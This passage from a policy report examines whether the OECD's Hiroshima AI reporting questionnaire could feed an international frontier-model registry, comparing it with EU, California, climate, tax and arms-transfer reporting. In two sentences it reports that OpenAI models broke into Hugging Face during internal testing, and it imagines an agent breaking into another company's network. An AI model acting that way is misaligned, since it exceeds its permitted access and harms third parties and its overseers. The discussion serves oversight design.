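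National security laws make this harder. The Code lets developers redact a Model Report where those laws require it, so if the US government classified the results of its own pre-release tests, an American company might have to leave them out of its report to the EU. The two governments could then have different accounts of the same model's most dangerous capabilities, and the EU might not know what was missing.

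## How much of what an international registry needs does the questionnaire supply?

An international registry would need about nine facts on each frontier model, and version 2.0 of the questionnaire supplies only one of them, the developer's name. It covers four others as general company practice, and it has no field for a model's name, computing power, training dates or training location. EU filings contain most of the missing facts. The OECD could add them to its own framework but would need a separate form for each model and a secure way to receive confidential information.

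### What a registry would record

Proposals for registries began soon after ChatGPT appeared. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wanted each country to keep a confidential register. Developers would describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model or the data files. Governments would also make it illegal to use an unregistered model, which would give customers a reason to check that a model was registered.

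Hadfield and others turned the idea into a detailed form a year later in *AI Model Registries*. Developers would give their legal name and company registration number, a unique name for each version of a model, and whether that version is still on the market. They would also report a model's size and its training compute (the total number of operations used in training) to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%.

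Other proposals add to this form. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, include safety incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, includes the location and owner of the computing cluster, the group of linked chips that carries out a training run. A short list drawn from all of these has nine fields:

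| Field | What the entry would contain |
|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, registration number and a contact |
| Model identifier | A unique name or code for each version, and the family it belongs to |
| Training compute | Total operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Dates | Start and end of training, first internal use, and release in each jurisdiction |
| Place | Location and owner of the computing cluster |
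| Evaluation results | The tests, the scores and who carried them out |
| Safeguards | Protections against misuse, theft and loss of control |
| Incidents | What happened, when, and which model was involved |
| Later changes | New versions, capabilities or safeguards, with dates |

*AI Model Registries* also covers a model's architecture, or internal design, and Kolt and colleagues include training techniques. A first international registry could do without these, because developers guard them closely and governments can identify a model without them. *AI Model Registries* similarly leaves the source and copyright status of training data out of its initial form, because developers would probably resist and could delay the whole project.

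Some fields are useful mainly for checking the others. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Chips do not reach full speed throughout a training run, so an official might assume 40% of capacity. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

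If the developer had reported a tenth of that, the official would have good reason to ask why. Belfield recommends this kind of comparison, using a run's length, compute, amount of data and the capabilities the developer expects.

### Before training or before release?

The proposals disagree most about timing. Belfield wants developers to share information before training starts. He argues that governments otherwise first hear of a powerful model from a company blog post, and may then overreact. With early notice, AI safety institutes could plan their testing, and security agencies could help protect the training cluster from spies and saboteurs. Officials could also check later whether the developer had kept its written commitments, such as giving outside experts eight weeks to test the model.

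Several proposals treat early notice as a first step towards permission. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, companies begin by notifying their government of planned training runs. Regulators might later require a risk assessment, and eventually their approval, before a run can begin. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, would require approval from the start. The applicant would state the exact number of operations it planned to use and mark the information it considered proprietary.

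Two draft treaties are stricter still. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the report on a planned training run would include all the training code and data, and inspectors would have to approve the run in writing before it began. A related draft, *Article IV*, would require governments to report runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations to an international body and ban larger runs. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, so this treaty would prohibit the models that a frontier registry would record.

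A voluntary questionnaire can't support a system of approvals, because somebody needs the legal power to refuse. It could support simple advance notice.

*AI Model Registries* recommends waiting until just before public release to register a model. Early in development, a developer does not know how capable the model will be or how much compute fine-tuning will take. Companies also train many models that they never release, and registering all of them would create a lot of work. The paper also accepts that a model could cause harm during testing, and that governments should eventually look at models earlier.

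Opening a registry entry only when a model is released was a reasonable position in 2024, but it looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Such a registry could miss a model that causes trouble while its developer is still testing it.

Governments could combine the two approaches. Before training, a developer would open an entry with estimates of the compute and dates, then replace them with measured figures at release. The EU's notification already covers roughly the first step.

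### Three sets of forms compared

The crosswalk below matches the nine fields with the main EU and California filings and with the OECD's version 2.0 form. It omits New York, whose rules will closely follow California's from January 2027.

| Field | EU filings | California filings | HAIP version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model identifier | Name and version, in the technical documentation | Transparency reports cover a particular model; incident reports need not name one | No field |
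| Training compute | Evidence of crossing the threshold, in the notification; the figure itself only on request | No figure, though the law applies only above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No field |
| Dates | Release date; the notification gives a rough idea of when training takes place | Release date | No field |
| Place | No specific field | No specific field | No field for the cluster, only the organisation's country |
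| Evaluation results | Detailed results and samples, in the Model Report | Summaries, from large developers | Questions 2, 15 and 16: test methods, links to public summaries, how the company shares results |
| Safeguards | For each model, with their limitations | Mainly for the company as a whole | Questions 7 to 14: company practices |
| Incidents | A report on each serious incident, within 2 to 15 days | A report on each critical incident, within 15 days or 24 hours | Questions 3 and 23: whether the company shares reports and keeps records |
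| Later changes | Updated Model Reports, at least every six months for the most capable models | A new report for a substantially modified model | Question 15B: how often the company updates its public documents |

For the four fields that version 2.0 partly covers, the answers describe companies' routines. Under question 23, for example, a company can tick "yes" if it documents how it dealt with its incidents, whether it had one last year or 50.

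The answers could still help a registry find information held elsewhere. Question 16 covers how a developer shares its evaluation results. One option is "regulatory reporting", and a follow-up question covers who receives the results. From a careful answer, the registry's staff could at least learn which government to approach.

The EU comes closest to a complete entry, but a registry could not simply copy its files, because the AI Office may not have asked every developer for the compute figure. None of the three systems has a field for where training takes place. This is a serious gap, because governments that want assurance against secret training runs need to know which data centres to watch. The OECD could not fill it by borrowing a field from an existing law.

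### What the CeSIA mapping measured

In June 2026, a French AI safety organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. Ségerie and Salter reported on the OECD's AI policy site that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment".

About 46% of all the questions (58% of 80%) align at least partly with an EU requirement. Another 34% touch on something in the EU rules without aligning with it, and 20% have no EU counterpart.

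These shares are approximate, and CeSIA does not appear to have published the mapping, so readers can't see which matches it considered strong and which only partial. The percentages also don't quite fit the 31 numbered questions, because 25 out of 31 is 81% and no whole number out of 25 comes to 58%. CeSIA may have counted the lettered follow-ups too. The 58% may also be a share of all the questions, since 18 out of 31 is 58%.

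The direction of the comparison matters more than the exact figure, because CeSIA started with the OECD's questions and looked for matching EU requirements. The percentage therefore leaves out any EU requirement with no matching question, such as the compute used to train a model. If the OECD deleted every question that aligned poorly with EU law, the percentage would rise to 100, but a HAIP report would contain no more of what the EU needs.

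Ségerie and Salter use the figures to argue that a company can reuse its EU evidence when it writes a HAIP report. The mapping supports that, but it does not show that a HAIP report could replace an EU filing, or how much of the filing's content the report could include.

Comparing two laws from only one side can leave mistakes undetected. In *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, Fabiano (2026) tested this on 14 legal instruments connected with the AI Act, recording how one law related to another and then working out the same relationship again from the second law's side. The second check exposed six wrong article references, three inaccurate legal descriptions, and one case in which two published descriptions of the same relationship disagreed.

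The EU's Model Report allows a small test in the other direction. It has seven main kinds of content, and version 2.0 has related questions for four of them:

- the reasons for accepting the risks;
- test results;
- safeguards;
- outside evaluation.

The OECD does not ask developers to describe a particular model, their plans for the next six months, or new developments that change the wider risks. Even on the four related subjects, a developer can answer for the whole company without naming a model.

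### An invented developer with three models

A hypothetical developer illustrates the practical difference. It is based in California, also sells its products in Europe, and trains three models above both legal thresholds in one year.

- **Model A** trains in February and March and goes on sale in both places on 1 May.
- **Model B** trains in May and June. The company uses it for its own research from 15 July and never plans to offer it in Europe, so it assumes that the EU's rules do not apply.
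- **Model C** trains in August and September. It goes on sale in the United States on 1 November and in Europe the following 1 February.

The company sets aside chips a month before each run. It notifies the EU about Models A and C two weeks after setting aside their chips. On 10 June, it learns that an agent running on Model A has broken into another company's network, although nobody was hurt. It sends the OECD its yearly HAIP report on 1 September, and the OECD publishes it on 2 October, as it did with the reports from summer 2026.

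Now suppose that a registry clerk receives every filing on the day the developer sends it. (In practice, confidentiality laws would prevent governments from passing on much of this material.)

| Subject | What the clerk learns from the filings | What the clerk learns from HAIP reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 January: a model above the EU threshold is on its way. 1 May: its name, test results and safeguards | 2 October: perhaps its name and some results, if the company links to them |
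| The break-in | By 15 June: what happened, from the EU report. Probably nothing from California | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
| Model B | 30 September: a summary of the risks of internal use, from California | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
| Model C | 15 July: another large model is on its way. 1 November: a summary, from California. 1 February: the detailed Model Report, from the EU | The following October: perhaps its name and some results |

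From the HAIP report alone, the clerk would learn how the company tests its systems and who can approve a release, but might not learn how many models it had trained. Any details of Model A would arrive five months after its release, although the clerk could have read the linked documents on the company's website in May. Details of Model C would arrive 11 months after its American release.

The national filings also leave a gap, because no government learns of Model B until 11 weeks after the company starts using it, and the California summary need not include the model's compute or training dates. Under the kind of advance notice Belfield proposes, Model B would have been in the registry before its training began in May.

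The HAIP report is better suited to matters that stay the same across models, such as how the company screens its staff and how outsiders can report a flaw. A registry could use it as a company page, linked to a separate entry for each model. The frameworks that developers write for the EU and California cover some of the same ground, but HAIP reports are always public and their tick-box answers are already in a common format.

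### A form for each model

The OECD would need to add an annex that developers complete once for each frontier model, and decide which models count. *AI Model Registries* suggests a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same as California's. Its other criteria include a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on data about high-risk subjects such as biological weapons or hacking. With any threshold of this kind, most organisations that publish HAIP reports, such as a metro operator or a legal research company, would not have to complete the annex.

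The same proposal has a sensible way to limit paperwork. Developers would group related versions into a family and submit a full new entry only when a version exceeded the family's previous best by a set margin, for example 20% more compute, training data or size. For smaller updates, they would add only the new version's name. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family, and developers would check all their entries twice a year.

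The rules for a family's most capable model would apply to every model in it, to discourage companies from putting all their models in one family. A harder problem is that better training methods can make a model more dangerous without a 20% increase in anything easy to count. *AI Model Registries* also includes a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, but notes that reliable tests for these did not yet exist in 2024. The OECD could borrow from the EU Code and require an update whenever a new capability seriously undermines the developer's case for release.

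The annex should not take long to complete. Belfield argues that companies already have all this information, because nobody starts a frontier training run without months of planning. The OECD may soon have some evidence on costs, since version 2.0 includes an optional question about the staff time and annual expense of compliance work.

The bigger drawback of the annex is that it might drive volunteers away. Competitors could use a model's compute and training dates to estimate what it cost and when its successor might appear. A company that currently answers with links might stop reporting if it had to publish those figures. The OECD designed version 2.0 to broaden participation, and the few companies the annex would cover are the ones a registry most needs.

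Making the annex optional would reduce this risk, and a few willing developers could show whether the form works. But governments could not tell from an optional annex whether their list was complete, because a missing entry might mean that a company had trained no new model or that it had chosen not to report one.

### Identifiers, units and definitions

Each model would also need an identifier that works across borders. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues propose in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* that separate national registers share codes for AI companies and their systems. They take the idea from the Legal Entity Identifier, a code for companies that local organisations issue under the oversight of a global foundation. A model could then have the same code in EU and California records even if the two governments collected different information about it.

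An identifying code would take a developer almost no effort to provide and would reveal little. Deciding when a new version needs a new code is harder, because the EU and California differ on when a version counts as a new model. The simplest solution would be to give each model family one code and each version another, so that the EU and California could each match records at the level they use.

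Units need similar care. Two honest developers could count training compute differently, since one might include failed runs and the other leave them out. Chips can also work at different levels of numerical precision, so governments would have to decide whether a quick, rough calculation counts the same as a slower, more exact one. A 10% margin of error means little until governments have settled these points.

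Test results are harder still, because a model's score can depend on how the tester words the questions and which tools the model can use. Buckley and colleagues suggest a catalogue of standard measures, each specifying how to run the test and on what data. The OECD already has part of this in its online catalogue of tools and metrics, and the questionnaire has fields where companies name the ones they use. The OECD could add a field for the score, the model version and the test date.

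Agreeing on definitions would take governments more time than money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the United States passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure, but four years later still had not settled the definition of a single term, a reportable "critical" incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules abroad, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope may seem small but have often held up legislation.

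A registry could avoid some of this by recording facts instead of shared categories. An incident entry might contain the date, the model's code, the type of harm and the number of people affected. Each government could then decide whether the incident was serious under its own law.

### A format that computers can read

If the fields and units were settled, the OECD could publish a machine-readable schema, which is a list of fields with strict rules on what each may contain. Software could then combine records from several governments, find duplicates and flag outdated entries. The current questionnaire's tick-boxes would fit easily into such a schema, but its many text boxes would not.

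Buckley and colleagues recommend a common core that each jurisdiction can extend. They point to XBRL, a computer language for company filings, which allows national variations on a shared structure. In an AI registry, the EU could add a field for its random test samples and California could add one for internal use, and neither would have to adopt the other's requirement.

Most of the cost would fall on whoever maintained the schema. Buckley and colleagues want a new global foundation to maintain it, which national AI offices would fund and govern. The OECD could probably do this instead, but it would have to keep the core fields stable. It replaced version 1 of its questionnaire after only 15 months, and if a registry's fields changed that often, it would be hard to compare one year's models with the next year's.

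Developers who keep good internal records would have little extra work. Some might still object because structured data would let anyone rank developers quickly, and participants in the Tokyo meeting objected to a sample ranking.

### A confidential channel

Several of the nine fields are too sensitive for a public website, so Kolt and colleagues would sort information by who should receive it. Details of current and planned training runs would go only to governments. Information on risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers if they contributed their own reports. This would give companies an incentive to take part that is missing from the OECD's current scheme, where anyone can read a HAIP report without writing one.

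Belfield would split some items into a public version and a more detailed one for governments. A company might say publicly that its security was good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government where it stood on a five-level scale developed by RAND, an American research organisation. The same approach would work for most of the list. The public could see the developer, the model's code, its release dates and a summary of its tests. Governments would also see the exact compute, the planned training dates, the location of the cluster, the full test results and individual incident reports.

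The OECD's existing form is public, so this material would need a separate channel with secure storage, vetted staff and clear rules on access. The channel would be an obvious target for spies because it would hold details of unreleased models, their most dangerous capabilities and the addresses of their data centres in one place. Few governments are likely to meet all four requirements that Kolt and colleagues set for any government office receiving these reports: strong information security, technical expertise, the capacity to act on what it learns, and independence.

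A cheaper option would be to leave the confidential documents with national authorities. The registry would hold only the public fields and an index showing which government had which documents. Officials could request a document from their counterparts, the way tax authorities already exchange confidential company reports. A break-in at the registry would do less damage, but governments would have to trust each other's descriptions of files they had not seen.

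Developers who report voluntarily would probably be more willing to give dates and compute figures if their competitors could not read them. But they might also move answers that they now publish into the confidential channel. The OECD could prevent this by keeping every existing question public and using the confidential channel only for the new fields.

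## Have shared reporting templates in other fields become the format of mandatory filings?

Some have become mandatory. Governments began turning a voluntary template for climate disclosure into law within four years, and more than 120 jurisdictions now require large multinational companies to file the same tax report. The United Nations created a common form for reporting arms transfers 35 years ago but still can't make any country fill it in. The quality of the forms mattered less than whether somebody had legal power over those reporting and whether officials or investors needed the answers for their work.

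### Climate disclosure

The climate template came from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from large economies, set up the task force in 2015 with members from banks, insurers, accounting firms and other companies. In 2017 the TCFD recommended 11 disclosures, grouped under governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Like the OECD with its questionnaire, the TCFD could not make anyone comply.

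The content was also fairly similar to the Hiroshima questionnaire's. Eight of the 11 disclosures fall under the first three headings and call mainly for description, such as how a company's board oversees climate risks. Governments can therefore give legal force to a template even if most of the answers are prose.

According to *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help* (2026), the UK's duty to report comes from the Listing Rules for listed companies and from the Companies Act 2006 for large private ones. The first listed companies had to report for financial years starting in January 2021, less than four years after the TCFD made its recommendations. They could leave information out if they explained why.

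In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board built the recommendations into a climate standard. The board is part of the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards many countries already require, so governments had a familiar way to adopt the climate standard. It is binding only where a government adopts it. The UK has consulted on its own version.

In its last progress report, in October 2023, the TCFD found that 58% of the companies it reviewed had made at least five of the template's 11 disclosures, and only 4% had made them all. The disclosures are public, usually in a company's annual report, and regulators can act against companies that publish misleading ones.

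Saeri and colleagues describe climate reporting as moving from inconsistent voluntary disclosure to systematic measurement by researchers, then to a common framework and finally to a legal duty. They place AI disclosure at the start of the same path. The sequence fits climate reporting well, but the last step depended on regulators who already decided what listed companies had to tell investors and who added climate to those requirements.

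### Did compulsory reporting change anything?

Some of the evidence comes from an earlier UK law, which since 2013 has required UK-incorporated companies with listed shares to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) found in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* that these companies then cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Saeri and colleagues cite this result just after describing the TCFD, but the law came four years before the TCFD's recommendations and covers a much narrower subject.

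Downar and colleagues compared 24 UK companies with just over 100 in other EU countries, using data from 2009 to 2018. They measured how each group's emissions changed after the law, then took the difference between the two changes. If European emissions had fallen by 2% and UK emissions by 10%, for example, the estimated effect would be about 8%. This comparison removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as the European price of carbon permits. They left out power producers because the UK had introduced an extra carbon charge on them in the same year.

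The companies' emissions also fell relative to sales, by around 10%, so lower production does not fully explain the cut. Their profit margins did not change significantly.

The law revealed almost nothing new about the emissions in the study, which is the most interesting part for AI reporting. Factories in the EU's emissions trading system already reported their emissions by a set method, accredited outsiders checked the figures, and anyone could look them up. More than two-thirds of the UK companies also gave information to a voluntary climate disclosure scheme. The law required each company to add up its emissions and put the total in its annual report, where customers, employees and investors could easily find it. Downar and colleagues think this exposure put pressure on managers.

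So a common format can be useful even when developers already publish most of the information on their websites. But the emissions totals were based on verified figures for each facility, whereas a HAIP report covers the whole company and is not based on verified records for each model.

The result has weaknesses. Twenty-four companies is a small group, and the researchers counted only direct emissions at European sites, so a company could lower its figure by closing its own generator and buying electricity instead. The same law also introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the cut. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated that the law reduced emissions by about 16%, twice as much. According to Downar and colleagues, that estimate relied on figures companies reported voluntarily and on outside estimates, so the lower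 number is probably safer.

Downar and colleagues also list conditions, from an earlier survey of research, for a reporting law to change behaviour:

- the reporting standard is precise, and somebody enforces it;
- the public learns something new, or can find it more easily;
- the information matters to the company's value;
- managers are able to improve the result and have a reason to.

The emissions law seems to meet all of these conditions. A company's auditor reviews its report, the UK's Financial Reporting Council enforces the law, and directors can face fines for recklessness. The Hiroshima framework does best on the second condition, because it puts companies' accounts in one place, and worst on the first. It also includes hardly any figures that a manager could try to improve from year to year, so making the current questionnaire compulsory would probably not have an effect like the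 emissions law's.

### Multinational tax

The closest model for an international AI registry is the country-by-country report, another OECD template. OECD and G20 governments agreed on it in 2015 as part of a project to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. They adopted the form and the requirement to file it at the same time, so it never went through a voluntary stage. The first reports covered financial years starting in 2016, and tax authorities began exchanging them in 2018.

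The process has five steps:

1. A multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million works out its revenue, profit, tax, number of employees and physical assets in each country. It also lists its companies and what they do.
2. The parent company files one report with its home tax authority, normally within a year of the end of the financial year. The OECD supplies a standard computer format.
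3. The home authority sends the report to the tax authorities of other countries where the group has a company or branch. Both governments must have an exchange agreement and adequate protection for confidential data.
4. The receiving authorities use the report to decide which companies to examine more closely. They may not raise a company's tax bill on the basis of the report alone.
5. Governments review one another every year to check that each is following the common rules.

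Suppose a Japanese carmaker has a factory in Mexico with 5,000 workers and a finance company in Ireland with ten. It files its report in Tokyo, and the Japanese authorities send copies to Mexico and Ireland. If Mexican officials see that the group reports half its profit in Ireland, they have good reason to ask how the carmaker sets the prices its companies charge each other. They might never have learned about the Irish profit from Mexico's own tax records.

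If a home government doesn't require the report or fails to share it, other governments can, under certain conditions, require a multinational's local company to file it directly. This makes it hard for a multinational to avoid reporting by having its headquarters in an uncooperative country, and that country gains little by refusing to take part.

Participation is high but incomplete. IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* (2025), from a tax research organisation, notes that the 2025 review covered 142 jurisdictions, of which more than 120 had the necessary laws, up from 115. EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* puts the number with agreements to exchange the reports lower, at 101. By May 2026, 115 had signed the main multilateral agreement, according to Regfollower (2026), a tax news service. Two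 signatories can exchange reports under it only after each accepts the other as a partner. The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025) counts more than 4,900 exchange relationships between pairs of jurisdictions.

The United States has used agreements with individual countries instead of joining the multilateral one. Governments that wanted to share AI filings could do the same without waiting for a treaty that everyone accepted.

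The reports are confidential, although the EU now also requires large groups to publish some of the same figures. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) explains that the annual reviews cover each jurisdiction's laws, its exchange arrangements, and whether it keeps the reports confidential and uses them properly. A government that leaks or misuses reports risks losing access to them. The reviews leave checking the company figures to national tax authorities, which can audit and fine the companies that file them.

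The OECD writes the template and organises the reviews, but governments send the reports to each other. The OECD therefore already has experience supporting the kind of confidential exchange an AI registry would need.

The tax rule on who receives a report might also be useful for AI. A tax report goes to every country where the group has a company, whatever the group sells there. The EU requires a Model Report only if the developer releases the model in the EU. If governments used the tax rule for AI, a European country where an American developer had an office would also receive filings on models that the developer used only in California. Countries where the developer had no office would still receive no filings, although a dangerous model could affect them too.

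AI reporting would need a faster timetable. A group whose financial year ends in December 2026 has until December 2027 to file, and other governments may not receive the report until March 2028. By then, a model from early 2026 would be two years old, and its developer would probably have replaced it several times. Reports that old are still useful for choosing whom to audit, but not for preparing to test a new model or responding to an incident.

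### Arms transfers

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. Every year, the UN invites all its members to report the weapons they imported and exported in the previous year. The form has seven categories of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft, and another for small arms. Reporting is voluntary and the reports are public. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, runs the Register, and groups of government experts periodically review the form.

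Participation grew during the 1990s. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, recorded 82 participating countries in 1993 and 92 in 1996. Global Issues' *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014) reports that participation peaked at 126 countries in 2001, about two-thirds of UN members, and was down to 72 in 2012.

Participation then fell further. *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (2019), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, puts participation in recent years at barely 25% of UN members. It was particularly low in regions with tension and conflict, where openness about weapons might have been most useful. By the end of August 2022, only 40 countries had reported that year, according to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

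The UNIDIR paper's title was too pessimistic, because more reports arrived later. UNODA counted 69 in 2024, although another part of the same yearbook gives 65. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, counted 68 by early October 2025, still only about half the 2001 peak.

Part of the decline was less serious than it looks. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* links it to a lack of "nil" returns, which report that a country had no major weapons transfers. Most of the large exporters kept reporting, and UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90% of the arms trade by volume. A voluntary scheme can therefore be informative with few participants if they include most of the largest players. For frontier AI, that would mean adding Meta, xAI and the main Chinese developers.

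Nil returns would also be useful in an AI registry. If a developer confirmed each year that it had trained no new frontier model, governments could distinguish that from a failure to report. The confirmation would take a minute and reveal very little.

Countries are supposed to report the tanks they import to the Register, but reporting those they make themselves is optional. UNIDIR found that only four countries did so in 2022. An importer therefore looks more heavily armed than a neighbour that built the same number of tanks without reporting them. An AI registry could easily have a similar gap, since one limited to released models would miss those that developers train for their own use.

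### A treaty borrows the form

The Register never became compulsory, but governments put much of its format into a binding treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, 22 years after creating the Register. Governments that join must report their arms imports and exports every year. The treaty uses nearly the same weapon categories as the Register, and countries can submit the same information to both.

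Since 2021, the treaty's reporting template has also included a box that countries can tick to let the UN use their treaty report for the Register. Stohl and Bramlett found that the box was ticked in 36 of the 50 public treaty reports for 2024. UNODA attributes the Register's recovery partly to this sharing of reports.

This is an unusually easy way to connect a voluntary form with a mandatory one. A national AI filing could include a similar box that would let the government pass the public parts to the OECD. The developer would write the information once, and the OECD would receive a copy of what the developer had filed under legal penalty. The two forms would need matching fields.

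The treaty makes reporting a legal obligation, but many governments still report late or not at all. Of the 113 governments that had to report on 2024, 44% did so on time, and 64% had done so by early October 2025. Twenty-three had never submitted a required report. Compliance was highest for the first year of reporting, at 87%, and has mostly declined since, although late reports may still raise the recent figures. The treaty's secretariat sends reminders, but no body under the treaty can fine governments that ignore them.

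Compulsory reporting has also brought more secrecy. Every Register report is public, but governments can restrict their treaty reports to other treaty members, and about 30% of treaty reports are private. Ten countries, including China and Brazil, kept their treaty reports for 2024 private but reported publicly to the Register for that year. Stohl and Bramlett do not know why, but suggest that some governments may not want to reveal their small arms exports. A voluntary public form can therefore still produce information after a mandatory one exists, so if governments created a confidential registry, they would not necessarily have to end public HAIP reports.

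### What gives a template legal force

The three cases differ most in who could enforce the form and who needed the information.

| | Climate | Tax | Arms Register | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over those who report | Yes, under listing rules and company law | Yes, under tax law | No, governments report on themselves | Available to governments, but they have not used it |
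| Regular users of the answers | Investors | Tax officials | Diplomats, defence ministries and researchers | A mixed public audience |
| Units | Tonnes for emissions, but mostly prose | Money and numbers of employees | Numbers or descriptions of weapons | Tick-boxes and prose |
| Outside checks | Auditors and regulators, to varying degrees | Tax authorities; governments also review each other | No formal check of accuracy | No check of accuracy |
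| Cost of staying out | Possible penalties | Penalties, or a demand from another country | None | None |

Mandatory reporting would be easier to enforce for AI than for arms, because AI reports come from companies, which governments can fine, while nobody can fine a government for failing to report its tank exports. The EU and two American states already have penalties for frontier developers. Governments could therefore make a version of the Hiroshima form compulsory through their own laws, without first agreeing on an international enforcer.

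A more serious weakness is that HAIP reports have no regular user. Tax officials use country-by-country reports to choose audits, and investors use climate disclosures to judge companies. Both would quickly notice if the reports stopped. No official depends on HAIP reports in this way, and a government is unlikely to make a form mandatory if its own officials do not need it.

One way to change this is to start with a few items that officials already want. For example, the AI Office could use a common model identifier to match an incident with the right technical file. It has less reason to require an account of a company's digital literacy projects.

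Like the successful templates, the Hiroshima framework has the advantage of a permanent organisation to maintain it. The Financial Stability Board and then the IFRS Foundation supported the climate template, and the OECD supports the tax one. But having a permanent UN office for decades was not enough to make the Arms Register compulsory.

### Where the comparison fails

Tax data are numbers in agreed units, drawn from accounts that companies already keep, although it can be hard to assign profits to the right country. HAIP answers are mostly ticked boxes and prose, and descriptions of red-teaming cannot be added together. Governments could put training compute, dates and locations into a tax-style form once they had agreed on how to count them, but they could not do the same with a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release.

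The TCFD's experience is more encouraging for templates that ask for prose answers. A law can make companies answer a question about governance, though their answers may still be too general to compare.

Even simple numbers can mislead when governments report them differently. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, governments may report either the exports they authorised or the ones that took place. In its report on 2024, the UK used both without specifying which figures were which. Norway wrote that some weapons had gone to "multiple states", and Iceland gave only the number of items. An AI reporting template will therefore need careful instructions for a field labelled "training compute".

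The number of companies also differs. When thousands of multinationals report, officials can publish useful totals without exposing any one company. Perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models, so a total for "developers based in France" could in practice be Mistral's figure. The small number makes confidentiality harder to protect, but it also means officials could read every filing and call the company when something was unclear.

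AI also changes faster than what these forms cover. The seven categories of major weapons from 1991 are still recognisable, though experts had to add drones. A euro and a tonne of carbon dioxide will mean much the same in ten years. But a capability test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be too easy for every new model next year. This strengthens the case for a stable core with other parts that the OECD can update.

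Finally, officials in the other fields can often check a filing against a second record. Both the buyer and the seller can report an arms sale, and a company's tax report should be consistent with its accounts. If an AI developer leaves a training run out of its filing, there may be no other record that reveals it. Governments could create one by having data-centre owners and cloud companies report very large computing jobs separately, but a developer that owns its data centres would supply both records.

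## Who would have to agree, and what are they doing?

The governments behind the Hiroshima framework have agreed to promote it. G7 ministers praised the new questionnaire in May 2026, and 66 countries and regions support the wider process, but none of them appears to accept a HAIP report in place of a national filing. Companies like the idea of writing one report for many governments, as long as reporting is voluntary.

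### The G7 in 2026 and 2027

The G7 (2026) digital ministers commended the revised framework at their meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026. They called it "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more coherent, and supported efforts to bring in more participants. Ministers had been less enthusiastic in December 2025, under Canada's presidency. They recognised that the framework helped users to trust AI and noted "the interest in its continued uptake", according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit that trains policy specialists and advises governments.

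The Paris ministers' most relevant plan was to start discussions on how to compare frameworks for assessing AI risk. These would include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies that test AI. They are the right bodies to work out whether two companies mean the same thing by a "critical" risk. The ministers set no deadline for the discussions and did not specify what they should produce. They also did not promise to use the Hiroshima reports in their own regulation, and they did not mention a registry of models.

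The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. It took part in the Paris meeting, so the Trump administration has at least gone along with praise for a voluntary form, but its plans for the framework are unclear. It has also kept its own arrangement for testing models confidential, which is an obstacle because others cannot match a shared form to questions they have not seen.

The US administration has no obvious reason to end a voluntary scheme that leading American developers already use, but it could ignore the framework for a year. The OECD would keep running it, but participation has tended to depend on governments promoting it.

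The European Union also takes part in the G7. It needs HAIP reports less than other members do, because it gets far more detail under its own law. A shared registry could still help the EU learn about models that developers never release in Europe. The EU would probably want that information in a format close to its own, since most of the relevant developers have already signed its Code of Practice.

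### Japan and the Friends Group

Japan has been the framework's most persistent sponsor. It launched the HAIP Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, 2025). By March 2026 the group had 66 members. A parallel Partners' Community of companies and international organisations grew from 16 members to 38 in about a year.

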